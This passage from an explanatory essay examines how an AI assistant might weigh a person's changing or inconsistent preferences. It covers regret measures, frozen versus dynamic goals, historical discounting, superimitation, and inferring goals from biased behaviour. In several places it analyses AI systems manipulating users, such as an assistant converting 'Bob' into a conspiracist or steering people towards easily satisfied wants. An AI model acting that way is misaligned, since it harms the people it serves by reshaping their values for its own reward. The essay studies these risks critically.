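If the AI converts him anyway, its regret is 30 − (−300) = 330. All of this comes from the first step, since conspiracist Bob approves of the rest. Over $H$ steps the regret is $110H$, so a longer horizon makes conversion a larger error, whereas under real-time reward it makes conversion more rewarding. The measure also gives a sensible result for the user who always preferred inaction, since inaction has no regret and the three-step policy that earned the highest total reward, 45, has a regret of 10.

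Equilibrium regret shares part of the lock-in problem. If Bob starts as a conspiracist, the equilibrium policy keeps him one, and doing nothing for three steps has a regret of 600. But if he recovers by chance, the policy leaves him recovered, whereas an AI using initial reward would make him a conspiracist again.

The two approaches also differ in who controls the AI. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI can commit itself to a plan in a way that people can't, if the user can't switch it off. In Kosoy's game, each self decides the AI's next action, which seems closer to the situation of a user who can override her assistant at any time.

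With the ratings alone, equilibrium regret must give the same result for Diana as for Bob, so the AI leaves her on the couch. But Kosoy's players can be unsure about their own reward functions. Suppose tired Diana thinks there is a probability $p$ that her energised ratings describe what she has wanted all along. A nudge is then worth $-100 + 200p$ to her at each step, and being left alone is worth $10 - 110p$. The equilibrium policy nudges her if $p$ is above about 35 per cent. Sceptical Bob presumably thinks his conspiracist self is very unlikely to be right, so the AI leaves him alone.

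Kosoy's model can therefore distinguish two cases that look identical in a DR-MDP by what each person believes about the self they might become. This leaves those beliefs open to manipulation, because regret leaves out changes the user doesn't foresee. If friendly conversations gradually raised Bob's $p$ above 35 per cent, the equilibrium policy would convert him.

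## Deciding which of a person's preferences should count

Each objective that Carroll and his colleagues compared gives some of a person's selves authority over others, and equilibrium regret lets each self judge the action taken at the time she exists. A designer needs reasons for choosing between these rules. The main positions are easiest to compare using a small example from Pitis's *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), restated here for Ana.

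Every evening Ana either studies Italian or watches television. Television gives her 0.5 and study gives her 0.3. She cares much less about future television than about tonight's, so its weight halves with each day of delay. The benefits of study come later anyway, so the weight of study falls by only a tenth a day. Seen from tonight, her plans have these values:

| Plan | Value to tonight's Ana |
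|---|---|
| Television every evening | 1.00 |
| Study every evening | 3.00 |
| Television tonight, then study | 3.20 |
| Television tonight and tomorrow, then study | 3.18 |

A student prefers to watch television tonight and start studying tomorrow. Tomorrow she will face the same choice and again prefer to put off studying. If she always acts on her latest preference, she will never study, which is the plan she ranks last.

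### Keeping the preferences she has now

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to keep using the preferences Ana has when she switches it on. It would then let her watch television tonight and hold her to studying from then on, which gives a value of 3.20.

Kosoy defended this answer in a 2017 comment on *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, a forum post by fellow alignment researcher Armstrong (2017). The human in Armstrong's model, like Ana, has a short-term reward and a long-term reward with different discount rates, and restarts the discounting at every turn. Kosoy argued that freezing the reward seems correct "by definition", because an agent who has to design a new agent now will usually prefer a design that follows her present utility function.

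Kosoy gives a fuller version of the argument in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A user with a utility function and beliefs acts rationally by choosing to run the AI that maximises that utility according to those beliefs. Kosoy adds that the question of which AI is good only makes sense within a model in which people have fairly well-defined values. She compares this model to the sun's centre of mass, an idea astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

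Armstrong objects that freezing soon removes one of the person's two sources of reward almost entirely. In Ana's case, the weight of television relative to study shrinks by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each day. After ten days it is 1/357 of what it was. Even if a film on the tenth evening would give her a hundred times as much enjoyment as her usual television, the assistant would still make her study.

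A defender of freezing can reply that this is what tonight's Ana wants, and that anyone who finds it harsh has probably described her wants too crudely. Real people usually want their later selves to have some pleasures and some say in their own lives. If tonight's Ana wants this too, freezing her preferences preserves that wish. This answers much of Armstrong's objection, but including such wishes makes the frozen preferences much harder to write down.

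The reply doesn't explain why tonight's Ana should decide. If she had bought the assistant a week later, the same argument would have let a different self decide, and allowed that self one evening of television. Kosoy's argument establishes what a person should choose if she is the one choosing, but it gives her later selves no reason to accept the result.

Armstrong considered two alternatives. One is to give both rewards the same discount rate, which makes the person consistent. He objects that this greatly increases the long-run importance of the short-term reward, as it does for Ana. With both rates at 0.9, endless television is worth 5 and endless study is worth 3. With both at 0.5, the values are 1 and 0.6, so she watches television for ever in either case.

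His other alternative starts from how the person sees herself. She may regard her short-term pleasures as a sin to eliminate, an indulgence to cut down a little, or a quirk to keep. The designer then looks for a consistent reward function that would produce roughly that mixture of pleasures in typical circumstances, but more efficiently. This fits how people talk about their own habits, but it moves the problem to her view of herself, which can also change. An assistant that talks to her every day could probably change it.

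### Following her preferences as they change

"Do what Ana wants" can mean the particular things she wants today, or whatever she wants at any given time. Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings. Supporters of "dynamic alignment" choose the second, so that an AI's goals change with those of the people it serves.

The best argument for updating an AI's goals as a person's preferences change is that people often learn what matters. Over a lifetime, a person may come to care about strangers or animals she once ignored, and she rarely wishes the change undone. An AI that held her to her views at twenty would treat them as better than everything she worked out later. It might also have a reason to keep information from her, since she might stop helping it reach its fixed goals if she changed her mind. Across generations, the same policy would give the people who trained the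 first AI systems lasting influence over people not yet born.

The television example is a problem for this view. Following Ana's preference each evening, which seemed the most respectful arrangement, gives her television for ever. Every one of her selves values that at 1.00, and study for ever, which she could have had, at 3.00. Supporters can answer that her wants include her plans as well as her impulses, so the assistant should ask whether she wants to be held to studying tomorrow. She would say yes every evening and want to cancel the next day. The assistant would then have to choose between two sincere requests, and the rule "follow her preferences" doesn't determine which one to follow.

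The other difficulty is influence, because an AI that serves whatever people want has a reason to make their wants easy to satisfy, as Bob's conversion illustrates. Supporters of dynamic alignment can point out that a person served by such an AI may still develop, whereas an AI with frozen goals has a reason to stop her developing at all. This comparison is fair if her development remains mostly her own, but an AI that can steer her towards whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy gives her no more freedom than one that keeps her as she is. Dynamic alignment also requires the AI to constantly observe what she wants, which she may reasonably refuse to allow.

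### Favouring the long-run view

Economists who study self-control often favour the preferences a person would have when considering the whole period in advance. O'Donoghue and Rabin judged the procrastinators in their model this way. They imagined a self who, before the first decision, has nothing to gain immediately and weighs all later periods equally. In the formula for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, this means setting $\beta$ to 1.

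Their reason was partly practical. A rule that calls one outcome better only if every self agrees often can't rank two outcomes. In their example of the person who must miss one of four films to write a report, the first film is worth 3 and the second is worth 5. From the outside, writing the report on the first Saturday looks better than writing it on the second. But the first self counts the second film at half its value, 2.5, and would rather wait, so the rule can't rank the two choices. By the long-run standard, the person who foresees her own behaviour loses 2 by writing the report on the second Saturday, and the naive person loses 10 by leaving it to the last. In the example of the single free ticket, the person with foresight loses more, 10 against the naive person's 5.

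The long-run view is persuasive because a present-biased person's self at each moment accepts it for every other moment. Strotz-style planning instead lets each self decide what to do in its own moment, which may leave all of them worse off.

It is less clear that a person judges better from a distance. When she plans ahead, she doesn't feel the tiredness or hunger she may feel later, and she assigns work that her later self will have to do. Many of the Berkeley subjects favoured their later decision even when commitment was free, so people don't always seem to regard the plan as their true preference. Defenders can make the criterion more plausible by restricting it to cases where the person regrets giving in, which makes regret the standard instead of distance.

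The criterion also depends on the model of the person. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, weighing all periods equally gives the same ranking as looking at them from far in advance, apart from ordinary discounting. For Ana, the two procedures give different rankings. If every evening counts equally, television ranks higher, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. If she looks ahead to an evening a month away, study ranks far higher, because television at that distance has almost no weight. So for some people with a self-control problem, "the long-run view" can mean more than one ranking.

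### A machine that assumes the long-run view

A designer who adopts the long-run view has to decide what the AI may do when the person's present self disagrees. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) proposes one answer and tests it on simulated people. A centaur is a team in which a human and a machine act as one. The machine proposes each action, and the human either allows it or chooses a different one, with a penalty $c$ for the trouble of taking over. Çelikok and colleagues made it a principle that the machine must never remove an option from the human.

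In their test, the human asks an autonomous car to take her to her favourite restaurant, which is vegan. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. She discounts hyperbolically, so she plans to drive past the shop but stops when she gets close. The machine discounts exponentially, by a factor of 0.95 per step. The experimenters score the journey by its undiscounted reward, a standard they assume without arguing for it.

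The simulated human expects the machine to agree with her from the next step onwards. It follows that she overrides an action $a$ exactly when

$$V_h - Q_h(a) > c$$

where $V_h$ is the value of following her own best policy and $Q_h(a)$ is the value of taking $a$ first, both by her present preferences. The left-hand side is a Bellman error of the kind Kosoy adds up. A person in this model therefore tolerates any single step whose error, by her own lights, costs her less than the effort of objecting.

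The machine knows neither $c$ nor how steeply she discounts, and learns both from her overrides. The results for a human who discounts steeply depend on $c$:

| Cost of overriding | What the machine learns to do |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.2 | It lets her stop for the doughnut, since she overrides every alternative |
| From 0.21 to about 0.4 | It takes a detour of two extra steps that avoids the shop, and she allows it |
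| Above about 0.4 | It drives the shortest route past the shop, and she doesn't bother to stop it |

When the cost is moderate, the machine first tries the direct route. She overrides it, and on later journeys it takes the detour, which greatly increases her undiscounted reward.

Whether the detour is help or manipulation seems to depend on what she asked for. She told the car to take her to the vegan restaurant because she wanted to eat healthily, so the detour carries out a request she made in a calmer state. If she had made no such request, the machine would be using her reluctance to take the wheel to impose a standard its designers had chosen. Never removing an option offers limited protection, because the machine picks proposals that she will find slightly too much trouble to refuse. The humans were also simulated, and the model leaves out the possibility that a real passenger who noticed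 the detours might come to resent the car.

In another of their tests, which concerns beliefs, the simulated human greatly overestimates the chance that her movements will go wrong and avoids useful ones. The machine has the correct probabilities, and it learns within about ten steps which of its better moves she will allow. Together they do better than she does alone, and better than a machine that ignores her likely overrides. When the human has the correct model and the machine has the wrong one, the machine learns from her overrides to act almost as well as she would.

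This symmetry is possible because the environment determines whose probabilities are right. No such fact determines whose discounting is right, so a designer can justify correcting Ana's weather forecast by pointing to the actual weather, but needs an argument about her life to justify correcting her taste for doughnuts.

### Giving every self some weight

If no single self has a clear claim to authority, all of them could share it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves much like members of a group who have to make one decision together, and argues that she should choose by a weighted average of their utilities. His main argument is that if she combines her selves' values in some other way, she can face decisions in which she picks options that all of her selves consider worse than others she could have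 picked.

The gym example shows how much then depends on the weights. Once Ana has bought the membership, exercising in February is worth +2 to her January self and −1 to her February self, compared with going home. If only these two selves count, and her January self has weight $w$ and her February self $1-w$, exercising is the better choice when $2w - (1-w) > 0$, or $w > 1/3$. But the units are arbitrary, and doubling the numbers used for her February self's values raises this threshold to $1/2$.

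The method also needs a rule about which selves to include. If sceptical Bob and conspiracist Bob have equal weight, the method favours showing conspiracy theories, because a step that shows one scores 0 on average and a step that doesn't scores −45. The sceptic would need about 65 per cent of the weight to prevent this. One could exclude the conspiracist because he will exist only if the AI creates him. That seems right for Bob, but it would also exclude the version of Ana who would be glad to know Italian.

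Pettigrew's approach allows a wide range of weights, which a defender can justify by pointing out that people differ in how much they feel they owe to their past and future selves. The approach may be enough for a person making her own decisions. But an AI acting for her needs specific weights, and whoever chooses them will decide many of the cases in which her selves disagree.

### Why a combined objective has to remember the past

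Even when the weights are agreed, the objectives may not combine into a Markovian reward, the kind reinforcement learning normally uses, which depends only on the present state and action. Pitis proves that if objectives discount the future at different rates, no Markovian reward can in general combine them while satisfying three plausible conditions: the combined preferences follow expected utility, are dynamically consistent, and rank two options equally whenever every separate objective does.

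The idea of the proof takes only a few lines. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the conditions on expected utility and indifference force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the separate values:

$$V = w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2$$

Now compare two plans for tomorrow onwards. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences between them in the two objectives' values tomorrow. Seen from today, each objective discounts its own difference, so the combined difference is $w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2$. But if the combined preferences are consistent and ignore history, they have their own discount factor $\gamma$, and the difference must equal $\gamma(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2)$. Therefore

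$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2 = \gamma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2)$$

If two plans are equally good by the second objective, then $\Delta_2 = 0$ and the equation gives $\gamma = \gamma_1$. If they are instead equally good by the first objective, it gives $\gamma = \gamma_2$. Both can't hold if the objectives have different discount factors. For Ana, the combined discount factor would have to be both 0.9 and 0.5.

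Letting the weights depend on history removes the contradiction. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. Television's weight goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and study's from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81. The weights now reflect that the agent has already had its evening of television, so it studies from then on. The agent needs to store only one extra number for each objective, so this takes little computation.

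These are the same weights that Armstrong's frozen reward produces, and after ten evenings television again has 1/357 of its original relative weight. Consistency puts the earliest self back in control. Pitis acknowledges this and cites a known result that dynamic consistency, together with some mild conditions, makes the first period a dictator. Giving every later self a positive weight hardly helps if there are infinitely many of them and their utilities are bounded. The weights must have a finite sum, so some finite group of selves at the start still decides everything.

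Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the influence of past selves fades. At each step the new weight of an objective is a mixture:

$$\text{new weight} = \eta \times \text{inherited weight} + (1-\eta) \times \text{weight by present preferences}$$

With $\eta$ at 1 the first self rules, and with $\eta$ at 0 every self acts for herself. To test the idea, Pitis let the agent's preferences change over the first ten steps, from enjoying play at any time to enjoying it only as an occasional treat. In Ana's terms:

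| $\eta$ | What Ana does | Value to the first Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Television for 5 evenings, then every tenth evening | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Television for 3 evenings, then every tenth evening | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Television once, study for 14 evenings, then television every tenth | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Television once, study for 50 evenings, then television every tenth | 3.198 |
| 1 | Television once, then study for ever | 3.200 |

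At 0.98, the first Ana loses almost nothing, and the later ones eventually get the life they prefer. This works because the compromise gives the later Anas control of the distant future, which the first Ana cares very little about. Someone who cared a great deal about what happened in thirty years would lose more from it.

The formula also assumes that preferences change by themselves. If later preferences count, an AI that can influence them can gain by doing so, and a lower $\eta$ increases the gain. A designer would raise $\eta$ to protect Ana from manipulation but lower it to leave her free to grow. No single value can do both, because the formula doesn't account for why her preferences changed.

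Differences in belief also make preferences harder to combine, because Harsanyi's theorem holds only if everyone involved uses the same probabilities. Pitis suggests imposing the probabilities of the agent that does the combining, which for an assistant would mean the AI's, whereas Kosoy's criterion uses the user's. An assistant combining the preferences of Ana's Wednesday and Thursday selves would first need to choose whose probabilities to use.

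### Treating the selves as one agent

Unlike Kosoy's sketch of a game among selves, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* begins with the simplest model, in which a human is a single agent with one utility function. Kosoy would extend this model only once researchers understand it well and find it clearly inadequate. She accepts that dynamically inconsistent preferences may require an extension, but thinks a person's selves might instead behave in effect like one agent because of superrationality. This is the idea that players who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same decision, and should choose the decision that is best if everyone makes it.

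Kosoy doesn't work out an example, but Ana's evenings can serve as one. If each self takes the others' choices as fixed, television is better tonight whatever they do, since it adds 0.5 and study adds 0.3. Television every evening is therefore an equilibrium, and an AI that went along with it would have no regret by Kosoy's earlier measure. If the selves are superrational, they will all reach the same conclusion, so tonight's Ana is choosing between television for ever, worth 1.00, and study for ever, worth 3.00, and she and all the others choose study.

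The superrationality argument is strongest when the selves are alike and each would gain if all of them cooperated. Ana's January and February selves in the gym example can't make such a bargain, because once she has the membership, exercising is worth +2 to one and −1 to the other. The argument also doesn't seem to help Bob, whose two versions want opposite things. Superrationality might therefore resolve much ordinary procrastination but not real changes of value. People do still procrastinate, so their selves cooperate imperfectly, if at all.

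Kosoy's proposal for serving this single agent is called superimitation. A superimitator infers a person's goals from her whole policy and pursues them much better than she could, whereas an ordinary imitator copies what she does. The superimitator's advantage might come from extra senses and actions, or from running computations that she can't.

The full design, which Kosoy formerly called Physicalist Superimitation and now calls Computational Superimitation, begins with a set of hypotheses about the universe. Under each one, the AI identifies which computations in that universe are agents. It then identifies the user by her causal connection to it. Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with the user, who sees everything it outputs while it observes much of what she does. No other agent has such a short and tight causal loop with it. The AI infers the user's utility function under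 each hypothesis and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across all of them, using the utility function it inferred for each. It excludes any hypothesis that contains no user or several.

Causal relationships also identify when the AI begins to influence the user, and Kosoy would have it superimitate only her past before that moment. Its score then depends on goals it can no longer change, so it gains nothing by making her easier to please. This removes the main defect of adding up ratings as they come in. If Bob was a sceptic when the AI started, turning him into a conspiracist would not improve its score.

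The rule resembles the initial reward that Carroll and his colleagues criticised, but it uses much more information about the person. In Kosoy's framework an agent is a program, and a person's program determines what she would do in situations she has never faced. The AI therefore has access to her entire policy, including how she would respond to new evidence or a long period of reflection, even though it learns only from her past.

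Suppose Ana eats meat when she first switches the AI on, and gives it up two years later after visiting several farms. Her program already contained this response to the visits when she switched the AI on. If the AI correctly infers that she has always cared about suffering and was missing some facts, it will anticipate the change and help her with it. If it infers that she simply values meat, it will keep serving that goal after she has given it up, and will disregard her explanation because it came too late.

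Ana's program also includes how she would respond to a clever salesman or to months of flattery. An AI with access to every possible Ana still can't tell from that alone which of them have learned something and which have been worn down. Kosoy relies on inferring a single utility function that explains the whole policy to settle this, but a person whose values really can change may not have one. The method also doesn't cover experiences that alter the program itself, such as an illness.

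A person's past preferences may not be free from influence either. Someone who switches on a superimitator after ten years of using recommender systems brings with her whatever changes those systems made to her preferences. And although the AI has no reason to change her goals, it may still have reasons to change her in other ways, as when Derek's assistant made him an unhappy poet to satisfy his ambition.

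Kosoy describes the proposal as informal and fairly speculative. Many basic questions remain open in the mathematics that is supposed to infer utility functions. The proposal's treatment of change is best read as a way to remove one bad incentive, which it does if the AI can really be confined to the past.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think that the choice among selves has no good answer because preferences were never the right thing to serve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences can't be fundamental. When a person's preferences change or conflict between contexts, it is unclear what aligning an AI with them would mean. The paper proposes that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. A narrow tool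 would follow criteria for its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

One advantage of such a standard is that the AI can't change it by influencing its user. A good doctor's duties don't change because a patient has come to adore her. If Ana's assistant has a duty not to exploit her tiredness, it still has that duty when she is too tired to care.

The obvious objection is that a good assistant must still decide which preference to follow within its role. Ana may ask on Monday to be held to her studies, then want to watch television on Thursday. Supporters can answer that human professions often face such conflicts and have developed workable habits, such as asking once, reminding, and then complying unless the stakes are high. A publicly negotiated habit is also easier to criticise than a weight hidden in a formula. Roles do seem able to settle many everyday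 conflicts this way. They offer less guidance for an assistant that shapes someone over thirty years, because no human profession has had that role.

*Constructive Alignment* keeps an objective, the person's experienced well-being over time, but makes the acceptable ways of changing her the centre of the problem. It describes preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values, and proposes five limits on an AI's influence:

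- The AI should not create lasting conflict between the layers.
- The person should endorse what happened when she looks back from her final state.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- Her factual errors should not grow.
- The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

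Several of the limits are not enough on their own. Conspiracist Bob would endorse his conversion when looking back, so endorsement alone would permit it. The limit on factual errors would probably stop it, and the limit on speed might too. Conflict between layers is also a poor guide by itself. An assistant could help Ana study Italian or persuade her that she never cared about it, and either would reduce the measured conflict equally.

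The combination is more convincing than its parts, partly because it takes account of how a change came about, which the formulas for weighing selves leave out. But the paper does not specify the tolerances, the baseline or the measures of distance. It acknowledges that once a model includes preference change, alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. It also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is a bad guide when a person's current course involves addiction or violence.

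Inconsistency may even be useful. *Constructive Alignment* cites accounts in cognitive science that treat some shifts in preference as sensible adaptations to limited memory, attention and control. Inconsistency may serve another function in Armstrong's model, where any single discount rate made Ana watch television for ever, and freezing her preferences almost eliminated her short-term pleasures. With two rates and a fresh start each day, a person can make long-range plans that ignore small pleasures and still enjoy the ones she happens to meet. If temptations are rare, this arrangement works well, and an AI that made her consistent would damage it.

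This argument doesn't always hold, because a trait that works well when temptation is rare can work badly when an app supplies it every minute. An assistant might then do better to change Ana's surroundings in the evening than to correct how she chooses. For example, moving the television out of reach would leave both of her rewards intact.

### What developers tell their models to serve

Chatbot developers have had to decide which preferences count before the theory is settled. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to attend to a person's immediate request and the deeper goals behind it, respect her right to make her own decisions, and give weight to her long-term flourishing. Anthropic contrasts this with media built for engagement, which can serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones.

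Anthropic's test for whether someone may come to depend on Claude is whether she would endorse the dependence on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally favour her autonomy over her welfare.

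This is roughly the reflective view with a veto for the present self. The assistant decides how to help based on what it believes Ana's considered goals are, but her present decision usually determines whether it goes ahead. On a Thursday evening, it might remind her of Monday's plan and then put the television on. She could therefore procrastinate indefinitely, unless she had asked it on Monday to be stricter and it gave that request more weight.

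OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, addresses some of the same issues through specific rules. It tells the assistant to help users rather than flatter them or always agree with them. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on supporting people's ties to the wider world, which discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Rules like these protect long-term interests that nearly everyone shares, so the model doesn't have to work out which of a user's selves is right.

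Endorsement on reflection is harder to apply when the AI has influenced the person who reflects. As a safeguard, Anthropic's constitution says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This would catch an assistant that secretly steered Bob towards conspiracy theories, but it is less likely to catch one that argued for them openly and sincerely for months until he agreed.

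## Inferring preferences and beliefs from inconsistent behaviour

To weigh Ana's selves against one another, an assistant must know what each of them wants and believes. The examples so far gave these preferences and beliefs as numbers. A real assistant has to infer them from what she does, how she rates things and what she tells it, and each of these sources can mislead it.

The standard way to learn from actions is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy, while the inverse method starts with someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. To do this it needs an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. The usual one is that they choose better actions more often and otherwise err at random:

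$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha Q(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At $\alpha = 0$ she chooses at random. A smoker who wishes every day that she could quit doesn't fit this model, because her mistakes are systematic, not random. The method will predict her smoking very well, but it will also assign a high value to smoking.

### Explaining choices by temptation and false belief

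*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) expanded the range of explanations the method considers. Each explanation combines utilities, initial beliefs about the world, a hyperbolic discount rate, a level of noise and a style of planning, which can be consistent, naive or sophisticated. A program simulates what a person with each combination would do, and Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the combinations that make the observed actions likely.

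Their test world is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A meal has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at close range even if the café is better overall. In one scene a woman sets off on the shortest route to the café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the identical branch nearer to where she started. The model infers that she is either very erratic or a naive planner. A naive planner who walks this way must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut when she is close to it.

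In an example with invented figures, the assistant starts out 90 per cent sure that the woman is a consistent doughnut lover and gives a 10 per cent chance that she is a naive café lover. A consistent doughnut lover would take this odd route 2 per cent of the time, and a naive café lover would take it 30 per cent of the time. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of taking the route gives weights of 0.018 and 0.03. The woman is now more likely to be a naive café lover, with a probability of about 63 per cent, even though she ate a doughnut.

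In another scene, a woman takes a longer route to the café that keeps her away from the doughnuts. She may be a sophisticated planner avoiding temptation. But if the noodle shop is closed that day, she may have set out for it, not knowing it was closed, and then settled for the café. One walk isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the model keeps both.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of her route. In the second, 71 people who were given no background explained one of the routes in their own words. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the same three explanations highest.

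The third experiment tested the inference that matters most to an assistant. Fifty people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54 per cent judged that she preferred the café. The model gave that preference a probability of 0.59, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because Evans and colleagues give the human figure a margin of error of 7 points, which is wide enough to include an even split. If each of the 50 people answered once, the 95 per cent margin should be about 14 points. The results therefore show that people don't simply assume that the most frequent choice is the preferred one, but they hardly support the model's answer over chance. Human judges could also be wrong about the walker, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard of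 comparison.

This work first appeared in 2015, and later researchers mostly developed one part of it at a time. Reddy and colleagues (2018) inferred people's mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect the world, and Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether an AI could learn a person's biases instead of having a designer specify them. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that irrational behaviour can make rewards easier to infer if the AI models it correctly. For example, a consistent person who walks straight to the café reveals only that she prefers it, but the woman who took the long way round also revealed that her preference isn't strong enough to overcome the temptation of a doughnut shop.

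### What actions leave undetermined

Skalse and Abate point out that earlier papers on hyperbolic discounters never worked out how much of the reward function an observer can recover. They studied this for noisy versions of the naive, committed and sophisticated planners, assuming that the observer has unlimited data and knows the discount function and the style of planning. Even then, many different reward functions produce identical behaviour.

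Their gym example is enough to construct a case. The table's first column gives Ana's original rewards. The second describes a different Ana, who enjoys signing up but finds being a member in February a burden, whether or not she goes.

| | First Ana | Second Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the membership in January | −1 | 14 |
| Exercises in February | −16 | −46 |
| Stays at home in February as a member | 0 | −30 |
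| Benefit in March | 30 | 30 |
| Never joins | 0 | 0 |
| Joins and exercises, with all months weighted equally | 13 | −2 |

With weights of 1, ½ and ⅓, the second Ana values joining and exercising at 14 − 23 + 10 = 1 in January, the same as the first. Both value joining and then staying at home at 14 − 15 = −1. In February, both value exercising at 1 less than staying at home. The two therefore behave alike whichever way they plan, but an assistant that gives every month equal weight should help the first Ana to exercise and keep the second from joining.

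We can change the rewards by subtracting 30 from everything a member can do in February and adding 15 to the reward for joining. In January, these changes cancel for a hyperbolic discounter, who gives February half the weight of January, but not for someone who gives February a different weight. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any environment that must end within a fixed number of steps, every reward function has an alternative that explains the behaviour equally well but has different best policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential discounter gives the next step the same weight as the observed person does.

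An assistant that is only meant to do what Ana's selves would do in the same situation can ignore this ambiguity, because both reward functions lead to the same actions. The ambiguity matters if the assistant adopts the long-run view or the situation changes. A free pass for February would be worth nothing to the first Ana if she stayed at home, but would impose a burden of 30 on the second. Watching her in more varied situations or asking whether she would like a free pass would help.

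Armstrong, with Sören Mindermann, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They dropped the assumption that the observer knows how the person plans. Behaviour is then the joint product of a reward function and a planner, meaning whatever process turns rewards into actions, and the observer sees only the product. At least three absurd explanations fit any behaviour perfectly:

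- The person is fully rational and her only goal is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly anti-rational and always does the worst thing by the opposite goal.
- She has no goals, and her planner produces these actions regardless.

One might hope to reject these explanations because they are contrived, but they are very simple to state. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that describes something. The true planner $p$ and reward function $R$ together generate the person's policy $\pi$, so a description of them is also a description of $\pi$:

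$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + \text{constant}$$

Each absurd explanation needs only a description of $\pi$ and a few fixed words, so it is at most slightly longer than the true explanation. A preference for simple explanations therefore doesn't reliably identify the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about people that can't be learned from their behaviour, however much of it is observed.

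Kosoy replies that simplicity can work if the observer measures how simple the goal is and compares that with how hard the goal is to achieve. A goal explains behaviour well if its description is short but any program that achieves it as well as the observed behaviour does has to be long. The comparison must include only programs that run reasonably fast, because a short program with unlimited time could play perfect chess by trying every game.

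For a good chess player, describing the goal of winning might take 1,000 bits, while the shortest fast program that wins as often as she does might take 50,000 (both numbers are made up). The goal therefore accounts for 49,000 bits of skill. The goal of doing exactly what she does accounts for almost nothing, because its description is as long as her own program. The goal of losing, or a goal that every action satisfies, explains nothing either, because almost any program would do as well at it as she does.

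This seems to rule out the absurd explanations for someone who is competent at getting what she wants. It helps less with Ana's evenings, where television and study might each explain part of her behaviour reasonably well. The comparison also depends on which programs count as fast, and on assuming that people's competence reveals their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs some assumption about people, and this one is much weaker than a full list of human biases.

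### Feedback that mixes goals with expectations

Developers often show people two short clips of an AI's behaviour and ask which is better. This gives the AI evidence about their preferences in situations they would never get into themselves. But a clip ends before the full outcome is visible, so people judge it partly by what they expect to happen next.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three accounts of how people score a clip. The partial return adds up the rewards within the clip. The cumulative advantage takes the value of each action minus the value of the best action available at that point, and adds up these differences. It is never above zero, and its negative is a measure of regret. The bootstrapped return adds the rewards in the clip to an estimate of what will follow:

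$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $s_T$ is the state in which the clip ends and $V$ is what the person expects from there on. $V$ may be badly mistaken.

In their example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid, with a small penalty for each step. Suppose the treasure is worth 10 points and lies five steps to the right, and the penalty is 1 point per step. Some people believe the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

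| Clip | Partial return | Bootstrapped return, ordinary grid | Bootstrapped return, grid believed to wrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step left | −1 | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| Two steps right | −2 | −2 + 7 = 5 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

If people judged clips by partial return, everyone would prefer the step left because it is shorter. In practice, someone who wants the treasure will choose according to her belief about the grid. If she wrongly thinks the grid wraps, an AI that knows it doesn't and assumes she scores clips by cumulative advantage will infer that she values something at the left-hand edge. With the bootstrapped account, the AI can attribute her choice to an exaggerated $V$ and leave $r$ unchanged.

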